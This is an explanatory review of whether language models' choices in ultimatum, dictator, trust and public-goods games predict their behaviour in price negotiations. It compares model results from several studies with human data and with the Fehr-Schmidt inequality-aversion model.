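# Do language models' choices in economic games predict how they negotiate?

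## The four games, open-ended negotiation, and what it means for one to predict the other

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide, send or pool money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists use them to measure traits such as fairness, altruism, trust and cooperativeness. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have often described the models in the same terms. For example, they might call a model "fair" if it splits ten dollars evenly with a stranger and "altruistic" if it gives away more than half.

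Language models can also negotiate over a price when given a product, a budget and a counterpart, exchanging messages up to a limit the experimenter sets. A game takes one short prompt, while a realistic negotiation takes many turns and more setup, so using games to predict how models negotiate would save work. Whether games can be used this way is partly a question of evidence and partly a question of what counts as predicting. Predictions from a game could be far off on how much each model concedes but still be right about which models concede most.

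### The rules, and how people play

Most of the research uses four games. Each is an elicitation task, a one-off choice designed to reveal a single preference.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer a cent. People rarely play this way. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which proposers offered 40 percent of the sum on average and responders rejected 16 percent of positive offers. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gathers 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 percent were between 40 and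 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. High stakes changed little. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent.

An even offer in this game is ambiguous, because the proposer may be generous or may fear rejection. The dictator game removes that fear by letting one player divide the sum while the other has no say, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred such experiments in *Dictator games*. According to Cochard and Flage's summary of the results, 64 percent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum.

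The average gift varies across samples. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the dictator game with 7,236 people, in samples representative of the adult populations of six rich countries. The mean gift was 43 percent; about half the participants gave exactly half, and only 9 percent gave nothing. Age may explain some of the gap between this mean and Engel's. Lim and Yu (2015), in *Aging and wisdom*, report that students made up 94.7 percent of the dictators in Engel's data and that older people were less likely to give nothing. Procedure matters too. In some experiments half the subjects are dictators, in others everyone gives and receives at once, and in others everyone decides but only half the decisions count. Grech and colleagues sorted Engel's experiments by these protocols and found that giving appeared to depend on the protocol. A language model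 that gives 40 percent is therefore more generous than Engel's average but slightly less generous than the six-country average.

The trust game adds a second move. An investor starts with, say, 10 dollars and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and the pair lose the gain from tripling. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to Lim and Yu, investors in these replications sent 50 percent on average, and trustees returned 37 percent of the available money. Kovacs and colleagues found 60 and 34 percent. Single experiments can differ widely from these figures. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports mean investments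 of only 29 and 38 percent in its two runs.

The amount an investor transfers in the trust game depends both on how much the investor expects to get back and on willingness to give money away, so it isn't a pure measure of trust. Kovacs and colleagues found that a person's gift in the dictator game accounted for about 12.5 percent of the variation in transfers, and the return the person expected accounted for 6.6 percent.

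In the public-goods game each player chooses how much to put into a common pot that benefits all but costs the giver. Kovacs and colleagues put people in groups of four and gave each person 10 units. They multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so every unit that a player put in came back to that player as 0.4. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, write the general payoff as

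payoff = (endowment − own contribution) + m × (sum of everyone's contributions)

where m is the return per unit, here 0.4. The game sets private and group interest against each other whenever m is below 1 and m times the number of players is above 1. If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 22 and leaves the others with 12. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

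People start well above that. Lim and Yu cite a meta-analysis of 711 groups in which the average contribution was 37.7 percent of the endowment. But contributions usually fall over the rounds, and in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 73 percent of players gave nothing in the final round. Suchon and Théroude say the usual explanation is conditional cooperation. Most people contribute as long as others do, but a minority free-ride, and the rest cut back when they notice. A group can therefore look much more cooperative in a single round than in the tenth round of the same game.

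### How researchers put a language model through a game

To run a game on a language model, the experimenter writes the rules as text, asks for a decision and records the answer. The simplest format is a constrained choice, in which the model must answer with a number or pick from a fixed list.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, used a looser format for the dictator game. By default, the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, told the model that it was a helpful assistant. The user's message then gave the model an amount of money, normally 10 dollars, and asked it to distribute the money between itself and a participant. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of that message by hand and ran each one ten times, because a model picks its words partly at random. They left temperature, the setting that controls the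 amount of randomness, at its default of 1.0.

The model could answer at any length. The researchers then had it summarize its answer in a fixed format that recorded how much it kept, how much it gave, or whether it had refused to play. They excluded refusals and malformed records, which left up to 100 usable splits per condition for each of the eight models. Claims that a model "prefers fairness" refer to the distribution of these splits.

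The numbers resemble human data, but a hundred answers from one model are repeated draws from a single system. Their spread shows how much chance and wording affect that system, whereas the spread of answers from a hundred people shows how people differ from one another. The 10 dollars in the model's prompt are also hypothetical, while Kovacs and colleagues paid their participants for one game picked at random, so a gift in the dictator game could cost the giver real money.

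### What haggling adds

Free-form negotiation is bargaining over several turns in ordinary language, with offers, arguments and counteroffers. The simplest case is a buyer and a seller haggling over one item. Each has a reservation price, the worst price at which they still prefer a deal to no deal. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 and it costs the seller 60. Any price in between leaves both better off. The surplus, the total gain from the deal, is 40 at any price, and the price determines how it is split. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. At 90, the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30, so the buyer's surplus share is 25 percent. If the seller's cost were 110, there would be no surplus, and a buyer who agreed to a deal out of friendliness would cause at least one side to lose money.

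A negotiator's share of the surplus and a dictator's gift both run from 0 to 100 percent, but one can't be inferred directly from the other because a negotiator faces several things that a dictator does not.

The largest difference between the games and negotiation is private information. A dictator knows the size of the sum and therefore what half of it is, but a buyer knows only one of the two reservation prices and has to guess the other, so may not know which price would split the gains evenly. The way choices turn into payoffs is almost never common knowledge in haggling, whereas Fehr and Schmidt point out that it was in every experiment they analyse.

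The guess can improve over several turns. A seller who quickly accepts an offer of 90, or quickly lowers the asking price, reveals something about the cost. What the seller says can make the guess better or worse. The seller might say that the item cost 80, or that another buyer is coming at four. These statements are cheap talk, meaning messages that commit nobody to anything and don't directly change either side's payoff, but they shift the price if the buyer believes them.

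Games and negotiations also differ in the role the player is given. A buyer is expected to push the price down, but there is no such familiar expectation for someone holding a ten-dollar windfall. A negotiator may also act for a principal, the person or firm it represents. Giving away five dollars would be generous if the money were the negotiator's own, but may be a failure to do the job if it belongs to an employer. People do seem to hold a stand-in to a different standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every way of splitting 10 pounds in a dictator game. Participants rated offers less favourably when a language model made them for a person than when the person made them directly.

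### One preference, different outcomes

A formula from Fehr and Schmidt shows how much these additions can matter, even for a player whose preferences never change. They start from the idea that some people have a social preference: they care about other people's payoffs, or about the gap between those payoffs and their own. Fehr and Charness, in a later review of laboratory and field evidence, conclude that purely self-interested people are in fact a minority. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt write a player's utility as

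U = own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

A gap that does not exist counts as zero, so at most one penalty applies at a time. The number α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since people usually mind being behind more, and that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to stop being a dollar ahead.

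Take a dictator with 10 dollars who gives away g dollars, up to an even split. The dictator keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so

U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

When β is 0.3, each dollar given lowers the dictator's utility by 0.4, so the dictator gives nothing. If β rises to 0.6, each dollar given adds 0.2 to utility, and the dictator gives $5.

In the ultimatum game, the player with β at 0.3 makes an offer to a responder whose α is 1. If the responder accepts s dollars, with s below 5, the proposer is ahead by 10 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects anything below $3.33. (For any α, the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α).) A proposer who knows this threshold offers $3.33. The same player gave nothing as a dictator, and offers a third of the money here only so that the responder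 will accept.

Proposers have reason to offer even more when they don't know what the responder will accept. To match the human evidence, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 percent of people will accept anything, 30 percent want at least 2.50 of the 10 dollars, 30 percent want 3.33 and 10 percent want 4.44. Against a random member of that population, a wholly selfish proposer earns an average of 3.00 dollars by offering almost nothing, 4.50 by offering 2.50, 6.00 by offering 3.33 and 5.56 by offering 4.44. The best selfish offer is therefore a third of the sum. The player with β at 0.3, who minds being ahead a little, does best by offering 4.44, which everyone accepts. This player would be hard to distinguish from a generous one by ultimatum offers alone.

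The formula describes people only roughly. It implies that dictators give either nothing or half, but Fehr and Schmidt concede that this is false. In one experiment they cite, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. They suggest fixing this by making the dislike of being ahead curved rather than linear. Estimates of the parameters also vary. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found means of 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β. Estimates of α were higher when researchers used strategic games, and estimates of β were higher when they used individual choices, which is a problem if the parameters are supposed to be fixed traits. Suchon and Théroude note that in public-goods games with unequal endowments, the formula implies that richer players should contribute a larger share of their money, but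 they contribute a smaller one. An imaginary player who follows the formula exactly is still useful for the question of prediction, because any mismatch between that player's choices must come from the situation.

So put the player with β at 0.6, the one who splits 10 dollars evenly, into the haggle described earlier. This buyer values the item at 100. The seller's cost is really 60, but the buyer wrongly believes that it is 80. At any price p below 90 the buyer seems to be ahead, by (100 − p) − (p − 80), or 180 − 2p, and so

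U = (100 − p) − 0.6(180 − 2p) = 0.2p − 8

The buyer's utility rises with the price up to 90, so the buyer prefers paying 90 to paying 85 and settles at 90, where each side appears to gain 10. The seller actually gains 30, which leaves the buyer with a quarter of the surplus. A stubborn seller could get more. If the buyer's α is 1, the buyer will accept any price up to 93.33, and at that price keeps only a sixth of the surplus.

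A buyer with β at 0.3 and the same wrong belief instead wants the lowest price the seller will take. If the buyer assumes that sellers care only about money, it expects that price to be 80, which happens to be the true midpoint. The table compares the two buyers, first with the wrong belief and then with the right one, assuming the seller accepts any price that covers the cost.

| Buyer's β | Gift as dictator, out of 10 | Seller's cost, as the buyer believes it | Price paid | Share of the real surplus left to the seller |
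|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 80 | 90 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 60 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

When buyers have correct beliefs, the dictator game predicts the haggle perfectly. The buyer who gives half in the game also gives half in the haggle, and the one who gives nothing in the game gives nothing in the haggle. When they have the wrong belief, the prediction is off by 25 points for the fair-minded buyer and 50 for the selfish one. A price of 80 could come from a well-informed, fair-minded buyer or a badly informed, selfish one, and we cannot tell which from the price alone.

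Something similar happens with real people when competition is added instead of private information. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers made simultaneous offers to a single responder, who could accept the best one. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting essentially the whole sum. Ultimatum games in the same countries had not produced such unequal splits. Fehr and Schmidt argue that the same preferences can explain both results. With nine proposers competing, none could bring about an equal split alone, so even a proposer who hated inequality did better by outbidding the rest.

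### Three things "predict" can mean

In test design, predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts behaviour in a different setting. Saying that games predict negotiation in this sense can mean at least three different things.

The most demanding sense of "predict" is that the level of generosity carries over. For example, a model that gives away half as a dictator would also leave the other side about half of the surplus when it negotiates. Testing this requires measuring the same model's generosity in both tasks on a common scale. The fair-minded buyer with the wrong belief fails this test because it gives 50 percent in the game and 75 percent in the deal.

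A weaker claim is that the games predict only how models rank in negotiations. Models that give more in the games would also leave more to the other side when they negotiate. In the first two rows of the table, the games predict the wrong share for both buyers but the right order, since the buyer who gave more as a dictator also left more to the seller. That order holds only because both buyers have the same belief about the seller's cost. If the buyer with β at 0.3 had put the cost at 85, while the buyer with β at 0.6 knew it was 60, the selfish buyer would have left the seller 62.5 percent and the fair-minded one 50 percent. Models that differ in how well they infer a cost, or in how readily they believe a seller's claims, could therefore swap places for reasons unrelated to generosity.

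Comparing rankings also requires a fair number of models, and their choices have to differ. With eight models, as in the study by Einwiller and colleagues, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If most models choose the same even split in a dictator game, the game produces hardly any ranking to compare with their ranking in negotiation.

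The third claim is about change. Suppose that an instruction, such as an order to look after one's own interests, lowers β from 0.6 to 0.3. The gift in the dictator game falls from half to nothing. In the haggle with the wrong belief, the price falls from 90 to 80 and the seller's share from 75 to 50 percent. The gift and the seller's share both fall, though the share falls by half as many percentage points. A firm that only wanted to know whether a new instruction makes its purchasing agent tougher could learn that from the game, even though the game gets the level wrong. This claim has limits too. Telling the fair-minded buyer the seller's true cost lowers the price from 90 to 80, and nothing in the dictator game corresponds to that change.

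In human data, one of these claims can hold without the other. Kovacs and colleagues' participants gave 43 percent as dictators and sent 60 percent as investors, so the level did not carry over, but those who gave more in one game tended to send more in the other. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a stricter version of this comparison, in which the same people play several games and researchers estimate each person's α and β from one game, then check whether those values fit the person's choices in the others. The same design works for language models, with a negotiation replacing one of the games. It is also easier to run, because a model that starts each task in a fresh session has no memory of the last one.

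## What models do in the four games

Early studies of language models in these games mostly found them about as generous as people, or more so. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed that models could stand in for human subjects. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 tended to be fairer and more cooperative than people. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, found that where ChatGPT differed from the average person, it tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. But when Aher and colleagues (2023) tried the ultimatum game on eight early OpenAI models, only one matched people's sense of which offers are fair, according to Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. Newer models differ far more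 from one another. Some offer a stranger almost nothing and some give away most of the money, and a single model can do both depending on whose money it is.

### Offers from almost nothing to more than half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, ran the ultimatum game on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and five smaller models that anyone can download. The sum was a hypothetical 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. In half of the proposer prompts the model split the money on its own behalf, and in the other half a user had the money and asked the model how much to propose. The other player was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, reduced from an initial 100 because the answers barely varied. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept.

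These are the averages over all conditions:

| Model | Offer as proposer | Lowest acceptable share as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer about 40 percent. GPT-5 mini is close to the textbook selfish player in both roles, since it offers little and would accept two cents out of 10 dollars. The two models that offer more than half on average are the smallest of the six, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

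Offers above half are hard to explain as fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a proposer who gives away more than half loses money and also ends up with less than the responder, and a responder with the same kind of preferences would already have accepted an even split. Araujo and Uhlig call this behaviour an "altruistic mode", but many of the explanations that the models wrote alongside their offers describe rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as a way to avoid it. In one, Mistral 7B advises a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. That advice misjudges what the other side will accept, and it need not involve any kindness. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show what produced the number, so the ultimatum offers alone can't establish whether the models were being altruistic or trying to avoid rejection.

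They also suggest that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that uses people's ratings to make a model helpful and polite. They don't compare a model before and after that stage, so their experiment doesn't test this. GPT-5 mini is also a trained assistant, yet it offers only 7.5 percent.

Models that offer more also tend to demand more. The rank correlation between offers and demands in the table is about 0.77, which is not statistically significant with only six models (the threshold is about 0.89). A model that was simply generous would make high offers and low demands, and only Llama 3.3 70B looks much like that. High offers with high demands would be consistent with a model expecting roughly equal splits, whichever side it is on.

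Some models' offers differ greatly between roles, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 70B averages 44 percent, but in the 10-dollar game, Araujo and Uhlig's fitted estimates put its offer at about 92 percent when it plays for itself and 20 percent when it advises a user. GPT-5 mini offers a person about 18 percent of its own money but recommends that a user offer a person only about 4 percent. DeepSeek's model and Llama 3.2 3B also give away less of a user's money than of their own, while the role makes no clear difference to Gemma's or Mistral's offers. Four of the six models offer more to a person than to an AI. DeepSeek's model is the most consistent. At every stake, it offers a person about half, whoever owns the money, and advises users to offer an AI 10 percent.

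This matters for negotiation because an agent that bargains over a price usually does so on someone else's behalf. Researchers usually run these games with prompts in which the model plays for itself, and those prompts may be less relevant than the ones in which it plays for someone else.

Higher stakes made four of the models less generous. On the fitted trend, Llama 3.2 3B goes from giving away 83 percent of 10 dollars to 44 percent of 10,000 dollars, and Mistral goes from 70 to 54 percent. The share GPT-5 mini gives doesn't change with the stakes. Gemma's share rises from 15 to 32 percent, mostly because its advice to users facing an AI becomes more generous as the sum grows.

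Araujo and Uhlig then estimate how much money the proposers forgo. They assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25 percent, and that an AI responder applies the model's own average minimum. A proposer can therefore keep at most 75 percent of the sum when playing against a person. A proposer who offers half keeps 50 percent and forgoes a third of that maximum. An offer of 20 percent counts as rejected, so the proposer forgoes everything.

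By this measure, every model forgoes a lot in at least some conditions, but the figure combines two opposite mistakes, offering too much and offering too little. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against an AI, forgoes 96 percent of the attainable payoff because it gives nearly all the money away. GPT-5 mini, advising one person on an offer to another, forgoes about 92 percent because it recommends offers that the recipient is assumed to refuse. The sharp cutoff exaggerates the second mistake, since an offer of almost nothing would forgo only half the attainable payoff in the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume. We can't tell from a low payoff in this game whether a model would negotiate softly or so hard that it loses deals.

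### Generosity or fear of rejection

In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the gift, so the gap between a model's ultimatum offer and its dictator gift roughly measures how much of the offer is protection against rejection. For people, the gap is about 12 percentage points, based on the averages in the meta-analyses.

A player who understands the game can still have a gap of zero. The fair-minded player with a β of 0.6 gives half in both games, because that player prefers an even split and no responder refuses it. A negative gap is much harder to justify. Suppose a dictator's preferred gift is g. In the ultimatum game, an offer below g would please the same player less if accepted, and the responder would be no more likely to accept it. A player with stable preferences would therefore offer less under threat of rejection only if they expected responders to reject better offers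 more often than worse ones.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They copied an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in north-east India with four stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees, wrote a matching dictator game, and collected up to 300 answers from each model for each game and stake.

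The table gives each model's average over the five stakes, as a share of the sum.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
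| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

(Two labels are doubtful. The paper's own list of model versions gives Opus 4.5 for "Opus 4.1" and GPT-5 for "GPT-5.1".)

Only the first five models offer more when the responder can refuse, and at the highest stake GPT-3.5 Turbo offers less. Opus 4.1's average ultimatum offer of 19 percent matches that of the Indian villagers, but it gives away almost nothing as a dictator, so nearly all of its offer is protection against rejection. GPT-5.1 offers 45 percent in the ultimatum game and about a quarter less as a dictator. Before answering, DeepSeek-R1 writes out reasoning about how little it can offer without being refused. It notes that people in such experiments often reject offers below 20 percent, yet its most common offer is a single rupee.

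Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models don't grasp the difference between the two games. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 clearly get something wrong, since their offers fall by more than 25 points when the responder gains the power to refuse, but the prompt could also explain the drop. The models were given instructions that Andersen and colleagues had designed to draw out low offers. In both games, the instructions tell the proposer that the smallest offer earns the most money. The ultimatum version adds a paragraph arguing that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. A model that takes this as advice will offer less in the ultimatum game, whether or not it understands the threat of refusal. The villagers were given the same paragraph and offered far less than the usual 40 percent.

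Because of the same instructions, the figures in the table are a poor guide to what these models would do under a neutral description. Affonso (2026) used plainer prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that Anthropic's Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, compared with 37 and 19 percent for the two Claude models here.

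The villagers' offers fell steadily from 24 percent of the smallest sum to 12 percent of the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, from 6 percent to nothing. Opus 4.1 offered 23 percent at 20 rupees, 37 percent at 200, 8 percent at 2,000 and about 13 percent at the top two stakes. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees in all 300 answers and exactly 20 percent of 2,000 rupees in all of another 300. There is no economic reason for this drop from 50 to 20 percent. Most models also offered less when the prompt mentioned that they already owned 493 rupees, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. Prior wealth had made no significant difference to people's offers.

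Newer models are somewhat better at getting the direction of the gap right. GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro get it right, while the older GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro get it wrong. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the set, mostly gets it right, and Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest, doesn't.

### Trust, repayment and repetition

The most detailed comparison of models with people in the trust game is already old. Ou and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Investor and trustee each began with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled as usual, and the trustee could return any of the points they then held. The human data come from 82 women who had played nearly the same game in an earlier laboratory study.

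In a single round, all three models sent about half of their points, as the women did, and Claude sent slightly more than the other two. As trustees, the models returned a larger share of what they held than the women did. The women returned 17 percent, Claude about 23, Bard about 27 and ChatGPT-4 about 32. These shares are lower than the meta-analysis's 37 percent partly because the trustees' own 12 points are included in what they could return. An investor who sends 8 points leaves the trustee holding 36 and needs 22 percent of that back to break even. At these average rates, investors would lose points with the women, roughly break even with Claude and come out well ahead with ChatGPT-4.

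When the same pair was to play six rounds instead of one, people sent and returned more from the first round, and the share they returned doubled to 34 percent. ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent. Claude and Bard returned only about 21 and 18 percent, less than people, although both had returned a larger share than people in the single-round game. Claude was the only model that sent as much as people in the first round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard still sent about half their money, a fifth to a quarter less than people.

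Human investors also responded to their partner's behavior. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more, the investor's next transfer rose by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed their transfers, and Claude sent about 2 points less after a more generous return. In a variant where a die roll could end the game early, the models' few signs of adjustment changed or vanished, and Ou and colleagues attributed them to chance. These responses are more relevant to negotiation than the opening transfers are, because haggling consists largely of responding to the other side's last move.

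The procedure may explain part of the result. Each request had the model play both sides of 30 single-round games or 5 repeated ones, so it never had to wait for a separate partner's moves. The models also varied much less than people did. The standard deviation of the women's transfers was twice that of any model's.

Ou and colleagues also asked the models to play selfish or unselfish people, and changing the persona affected the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model. In the single round, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 percent when playing a selfish person and 73 percent when playing an unselfish one. Claude returned nothing when playing a selfish person. If games predict anything about negotiation, it may be easier to predict which way an instruction shifts a model's behavior than how much the model trusts by default.

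Trust varies far more among the 25 models in Affonso's more recent battery than among the three chatbots of 2023. On a trust index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scores 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.66.

### Public goods and the effect of reasoning

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) both reported that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less to the common good. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two as finding that reasoning models free-ride more and act more selfishly. The result is intuitive, since a model that works through the payoffs will find that it earns more by free-riding.

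Tewolde and colleagues' own results suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation. They tested six models on four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. One was a three-player public-goods game. Each player earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2. Another was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player gets nothing. The other two were a simplified trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices.

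In single-round games with nothing added to support cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public-goods game. Average earnings in the public-goods game were 1.017 points, barely above the 1 point that players would earn if everyone free-rode. Across all four games, the six models achieved about 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

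Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not its reasoning was switched on, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models, which may have spread the tendency to defect. Affonso's data fit the view that the reasoning step itself has little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39 to 40 percent of cases with or without extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 percent without it and 26.5 percent with it. These are only two models, but comparing each with itself keeps nearly everything except the reasoning constant, unlike comparing a reasoning model with a different model.

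Models in CoopEval almost always defected, but Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximize its own points, as is usual when testing game theory. Under that instruction, defecting is the correct answer in the prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that these models can find the selfish move and will make it when told to, but it is little evidence of what they would do without such an instruction.

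The same models, still instructed to be selfish, cooperated when cooperating served their own interests. Pairs captured 59 percent of the possible gain when they played the dilemmas repeatedly, and 80 percent when they could first agree on binding side payments. They mostly justified cooperating by citing their own payoff, as one would expect from a self-interested player who understands the rules.

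### Providers and generations

Affonso's prompts gave the models no goal. They described the rules and the history so far, and labeled the options with neutral letters. Most games ran for ten rounds, which the models knew in advance. In the dilemmas, mainly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played only once. But the 25 models behaved much alike in auctions and coordination games.

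A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. The four larger Claude models were between 69 and 72 percent, and the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku were near 40. Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 57 for Gemini 3. OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 for GPT-5 Mini.

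Affonso describes OpenAI's decline in cooperation as 33-fold, but that figure compares a Mini model with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. From Mini to Mini, the decline is eightfold, which is still very large. It doesn't extend to OpenAI's bigger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. A firm that replaced one small model with its successor could therefore get a very different player, but it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's models in general have become selfish.

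Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano also faced different sets of opponents, which weakens the comparison between them. Affonso ran the nine frontier models once per condition, and only against fixed strategies such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. The 16 cheaper models also played one another, five times per pairing. Since most players cooperate less with a defector, the opponents could explain some of the difference in cooperation rates. It is better to compare how the models responded to the same move. After the opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent, so the two models do differ. After the opponent defected, the figures were 4.5 and 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore plays something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

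The final round comes closest to a one-shot game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1, more than 54 percent through round 9, and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly always in round 1 and still 57 percent of the time in round 10, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. A pure tit-for-tat player would also produce this pattern, because it treats the last round like any other and its cooperation rate falls during the game as some of its opponents defect.

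### What the games would lead us to expect

A few models appear in more than one of these studies, which allows a first check on whether their results are consistent across games. The results for splitting money come from the Chicago experiment and Polachek and colleagues, those for repeated dilemmas come from Affonso, and those for one-shot dilemmas come from CoopEval.

| Model | Splitting a sum | Repeated dilemmas, no goal given | One-shot dilemmas, told to maximize own points |
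|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gives 41%, offers 37% | Cooperates about 70% of the time | Almost always defects |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (labelled 4.1 for the splits) | Gives 3%, offers 19% | Cooperates about 70% of the time | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | Cooperates 57% of the time | Almost always defects |
| GPT-5 mini | Offers 7.5% | Cooperates 6% of the time | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Offers 92% of its own 10 dollars, advises 20% | Cooperates 14% of the time after cooperation, 22% after defection | Not tested |

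GPT-5 mini behaves consistently across the games. Llama 3.3 70B is among the most generous models in one game and among the least cooperative in another. The two Claude models cooperate equally often, but one gives away over ten times as much as the other in the dictator game. Some of this inconsistency may come from the prompts, which differed between studies. Still, a model's score for "cooperativeness" would depend on which game was used to measure it.

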